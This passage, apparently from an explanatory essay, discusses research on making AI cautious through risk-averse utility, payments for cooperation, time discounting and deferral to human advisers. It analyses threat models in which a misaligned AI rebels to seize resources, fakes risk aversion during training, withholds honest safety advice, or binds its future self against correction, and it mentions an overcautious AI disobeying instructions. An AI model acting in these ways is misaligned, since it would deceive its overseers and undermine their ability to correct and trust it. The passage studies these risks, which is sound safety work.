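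Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that newer models are closer to risk-neutral. In one test, a model chose between a sure payment of 5 to 15 points and an even chance of 20 points or nothing. They repeated each choice 50 times to find the sure payment that the model valued as much as the gamble, which was 7.57 points for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The paper treats 9.49 as exact neutrality, presumably because a model that prefers the gamble to 9 points but prefers 10 points to the gamble switches at about 9.5.

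Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and its answers varied more. The standard deviation of its switching point was 0.31 points, compared with at most 0.03 for three others, and irrelevant changes to the question moved its switching point by up to 1.46 points. One passage of the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but by these figures it was the least stable. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more consistent because they more often calculate the expected value and act on it.

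The two results need not conflict. A question about an annual portfolio may lead a model to repeat ordinary financial advice, while a game with points may lead it to do arithmetic. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates how strongly a model responds to rising risk from its overall bias towards caution or boldness, which a single score would mix. The larger gap in the evidence about catastrophes is that Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances. They name low probabilities of extreme outcomes as a case for later work.

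Less is known about how AI systems value delayed rewards. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to offer a model two rewards at different delays and fit a discount function to its choices. It adds that the functions that fit people may not fit AI systems. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) likewise treats it as partly open whether AI assistants share people's bias towards the present. A fitted function would also combine impatience with doubt about whether the later reward will arrive, as it can in people.

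### Paying risk-averse AIs

The most developed proposal for making advanced AI cautious does not use time weights. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing value. Its target is the exponential utility behind the entropic risk measure,

u(w) = 1 − e^(−βw),

where w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future pay. With β = 0.01 per dollar, the AI prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

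The proposal is a fallback in case an AI turns out misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI could rebel, with some chance P_win of seizing vast resources and otherwise ending with nothing. Or it could cooperate for a payment x that it expects to receive with probability P_pay. The utility of any fortune is at most 1, so the AI cooperates if P_pay(1 − e^(−βx)) exceeds P_win, or

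x > (1/β) × ln[P_pay/(P_pay − P_win)].

If rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and the AI has a 51 per cent chance of being paid, an offer of about $394 is enough. If the AI is 90 per cent sure of being paid, $81 is enough. A risk-neutral AI would demand about half the universe. If the AI thinks rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the payment is to arrive, no offer works, and Forethought accepts that the scheme fails for an AI nearly certain of winning. It hopes that by the time such AIs exist, weaker AIs paid to help will have made them safe.

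The degree of risk aversion, β, can vary widely. At β = 0.000001, the payment rises to $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be worthwhile for very capable labour. But an AI with β above about 0.07 is so risk-averse that it would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

Forethought suggests several ways to train AIs to be risk-averse. Developers could describe this attitude in the document that sets out an AI's intended character, train on texts that portray AIs as risk-averse, or reward risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions. They could also add a steering vector to the model's internal activity while it runs. More ambitiously, they could offer real gambles during training and let the AI spend its winnings, after some vetting.

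Another method is to pay the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning, with payments chosen so that a risk-averse AI gains most by maximising expected return. For a return G between 0 and 1, a payment of −(1/β) ln(1 − 0.98G) does this. At β = 0.01, the AI receives $67 for a return of 0.5 and $391 for a return of 1. The payment rises steeply enough to exactly offset the falling value of each extra dollar.

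### What training has achieved so far

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on low-stakes gambles and tested them on gambles with astronomical stakes. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose the safe "Cooperate" option in 2 per cent of cases.

| Training method | Chooses "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
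|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Steering vector | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Training on worked answers | about 70% |

The preference partly persisted when the stakes increased by 98 orders of magnitude. But even the best models failed to cooperate about 30 per cent of the time. If each choice were independent, such a model would have about a 3 per cent chance of cooperating ten times in a row. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet a reliable failsafe.

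Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the desired attitude in first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse". A copy of the model that could read these statements then taught a copy that could not. They trained four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters on open-ended decisions and tested them on choices in other formats. On formats that differed from the standard benchmark, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the benchmark's own format. On two Gemma models the older methods did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model refused even favourable gambles when the two options were close in value.

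The training by Dhoot and colleagues also made all four models more inclined to choose immediate rewards. This was the largest consistent side effect. A cautious character may prefer early rewards because later ones seem less certain, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

The more heavily an AI discounts the future, the more it would have to be paid to cooperate. If it discounts by 10 per cent a year, a lasting wage of about 10 cents a day has a present value of $394. If it discounts by 10 per cent a day, the wage must be about $39 a day to have the same present value. A single payment must also grow with delay. At 10 per cent a year, a payment due in five years must be $633 to be worth $394 now, just as the penalty for a late catastrophe must grow with 1/d(D).

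### Curved utility and time weights compared

A risk-neutral AI could also decline to rebel because success would take too long. Suppose rebellion offers an even chance of $1,000 trillion after a year, and cooperation offers a 51 per cent chance of $394 now. The AI cooperates only if its discount factor is below about 0.925 per day. But an AI that impatient would give a loss 100 days away about 0.0004 times the weight of an immediate one, so it would also hardly care about other delayed harms.

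A larger prize would also make the discounting AI willing to rebel again, whereas no prize is large enough to tempt the risk-averse AI in the example. Time weights depend on when an outcome arrives, so they don't cap the value of an astronomically large prize. The exponential utility depends on the size of the outcome and can never exceed 1.

Neither approach penalises harm that does not reduce the AI's own payoff. If a chemical leak leaves the AI's bank account untouched, the diminishing value of money gives it no reason to prevent the leak. Developers could make payment depend on avoiding leaks, but they would have to anticipate leaks and detect them. The AI would also be less cautious about fines that arrive later, as is any agent that applies exponential utility to a discounted total.

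### Objections to the proposal

Critics mainly doubt that risk aversion would carry over from small gambles to a real chance of taking power. An AI that already has other goals might fake risk aversion during training. Forethought replies that risk aversion is a broad and simple training target, because the AI can have almost any goal as long as it prefers likely small gains to unlikely vast ones. An AI might therefore learn it before it can deceive its trainers. Zhang and colleagues' results give this some support, but their models answered hypothetical questions and had no hidden goals to protect.

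Another objection is that risk-averse AIs might accept payment until they are nearly certain a rebellion would succeed, whereas a risk-neutral AI might rebel early, fail, and give the public strong evidence of danger. The proposal's defenders answer that an AI will attempt an early rebellion only if it has some real chance of winning, and that people could pay risk-averse AIs to reveal their goals. Critics still think a failed rebellion would convince far more people than a confession in a laboratory. They are probably right, but relying on failed rebellions for evidence would be dangerous.

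Payment may also reward the wrong kind of work. An AI doing safety research could please its employers with advice that sounds good but fails years later. The suggested remedy is a basic wage for following instructions, plus a bonus once people can judge the advice. But the bonus is a weak incentive for this AI. At β = 0.01, a wage worth $500 already gives it a utility of 0.993, so even an unlimited bonus adds less than 0.007. If honest advice raised its risk of losing the wage by more than about 0.7 percentage points, the AI would withhold it.

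Risk aversion can also make an AI give too much weight to avoiding disasters. Forethought gives the example of a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare. It might disobey any instruction that slightly raises the risk of a terrible future. Paying the AI reduces this problem, because it could spend the money on making the disaster less severe. If it is 90 per cent sure that it could do so, it tolerates roughly a tenfold increase in the risk. But some instructions might raise a tiny risk a thousandfold, so Forethought advises against giving a risk-averse AI unrestricted welfare as its goal.

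### Asking a human adviser

An AI might instead avoid catastrophes by handing some decisions to a person. One theorem applies to an agent in a dangerous situation, where a catastrophe strikes with probability h at each step until someone removes the danger. The best policy removes it in T steps on average. At each step the agent can act or let a human adviser act. The agent does not know which of a finite list of environments it is in.

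The adviser does not have to be able to remove the danger alone. In safe states, it must never give up long-term value. In dangerous states, its probability of making an irreversible mistake must be no more than about h per step, and it must take the right action with at least some fixed probability.

Suppose catastrophes usually strike well within the agent's horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, and removing the danger takes far less time than that horizon. On a scale where the best possible value is 1, the agent then falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times

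h × T^(1/4)/(1 − γ)^(3/4).

The expression is the product of three factors. The first, about (T(1 − γ))^(1/4), is the fraction of its horizon by which having to learn delays the agent. Multiplying this by the horizon gives the number of extra steps the agent spends in danger, and multiplying that by h gives the chance of a catastrophe during those steps.

Raising γ therefore weakens this guarantee if h and T stay the same. A more patient agent loses a smaller share of its horizon to learning, but the horizon grows faster than the share shrinks. In most of the earlier results, patience helped by giving late losses more weight, but here the agent's objective already accounts for the catastrophe and the agent lacks knowledge instead.

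In one example, the agent must enter a code of n binary digits to remove the danger. An adviser who tries digits at random would almost certainly meet the catastrophe before finding the right code, but can recognise a wrong one. The agent can therefore propose codes and leave the final decision to the adviser. With a hazard rate of h = n⁻⁵ per step and 1 − γ = n⁻⁶, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4). Ignoring the unknown constant, a bound of 0.1 requires n = 10,000 and thus a hazard rate of 10⁻²⁰. The adviser's fatal mistakes must be about as rare, which is a demanding standard for a person judging plans made by a more capable AI.

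### An AI that cannot trust its later self

The economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argue that an AI with time-inconsistent preferences cannot trust its later self and may restrict what that self can do. This is the sophisticated agent's reasoning, applied to a system that could rewrite its own code or build another AI to watch over it.

It matters for any penalty that relies on such discounting. In the earlier example with separate discount rates for gains and catastrophes, the agent valued its plan to take one risk at 0.20 and taking the risk every time at −2.04. An agent that foresees its own choices would therefore give up as much as 2.24 to commit to the one-risk plan, more than four times the gain from one risky action.

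An agent that binds its later self stops after one risk, which a designer might welcome. But the agent now has a strong reason to control its own future behaviour, and whatever prevents its later self from changing course may also prevent people from correcting it.

The later self also has a reason to undo the commitment. In the precaution example, the agent would give up 0.16 at step 0 to bind itself, but by step 9 it would give up as much as 0.5 to escape. If it has become more capable in the meantime, it may be able to escape a commitment that its earlier self thought secure. An AI with exponential weights has no such conflict between its earlier and later selves, although it might still resist changes that others want to make.

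### Catastrophes nobody specified

Every penalty discussed so far requires someone to recognise the catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study what happens when the objective leaves out some catastrophes. In their model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes but can give the agent only an approximate reward function. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises the approximate reward. The paper calls the objective consequentialist because it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

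They define catastrophe relative to two baselines. An untrained robot with random settings falls over and does little good or harm. A supremely capable robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between these two levels, so a robot causes catastrophe by competently pursuing the wrong aim.

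Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires the reward function to carry an impractically large amount of information about the designer's true preferences. This information, measured in bits, cannot exceed the length of the message, such as a set of human judgements, from which the agent constructs its reward. Their argument also covers reward functions learned from human feedback.

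Time weights add very little information about which outcomes matter. Choosing γ from a thousand possible values conveys at most 10 bits. If the reward function omits poisoned rivers, every choice of γ gives them a weight of zero. Adding a penalty for a known catastrophe can rule out that outcome, but a sufficiently capable agent may find another that nobody listed.

The theorem assumes a fixed objective and an agent that optimises it extremely well in a world where nearly all outcomes are worthless to the designer. Today's systems optimise less thoroughly, and their developers revise the objectives when something goes wrong. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Discounting might serve as one such limit because it reduces how far ahead an agent plans. But a short horizon removes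 the agent's reason to avoid harm that comes later, and an agent can cause some catastrophes in only a few steps.

### From the training objective to the trained model

Developers cannot safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize power or cause a disaster, so its behaviour in those situations has to follow from what it learned in others. Training on tasks that take an hour includes no trade-offs between a gain today and a loss next year, whatever γ the developers used.

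The model may also learn a habit that happens to earn reward instead of learning the time weights themselves. In the number-guessing game, binary search is the quickest strategy, so a perfectly trained model would use it at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. Its behaviour would not reveal which value its developers had used or how it would treat a delayed loss. By contrast, the time preferences of Dhoot and colleagues' models changed even though their training contained no instruction about the value of early rewards.

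Researchers could test the connection directly by training copies of one model with different values of the discount factor γ, then giving them the same unfamiliar choices, some with rare losses at different delays. If the copies chose alike, γ would have affected only how they performed their training tasks. If they differed, the researchers would still need to check the difference at higher stakes, because the risk aversion that Zhang and colleagues trained carried over only partly.
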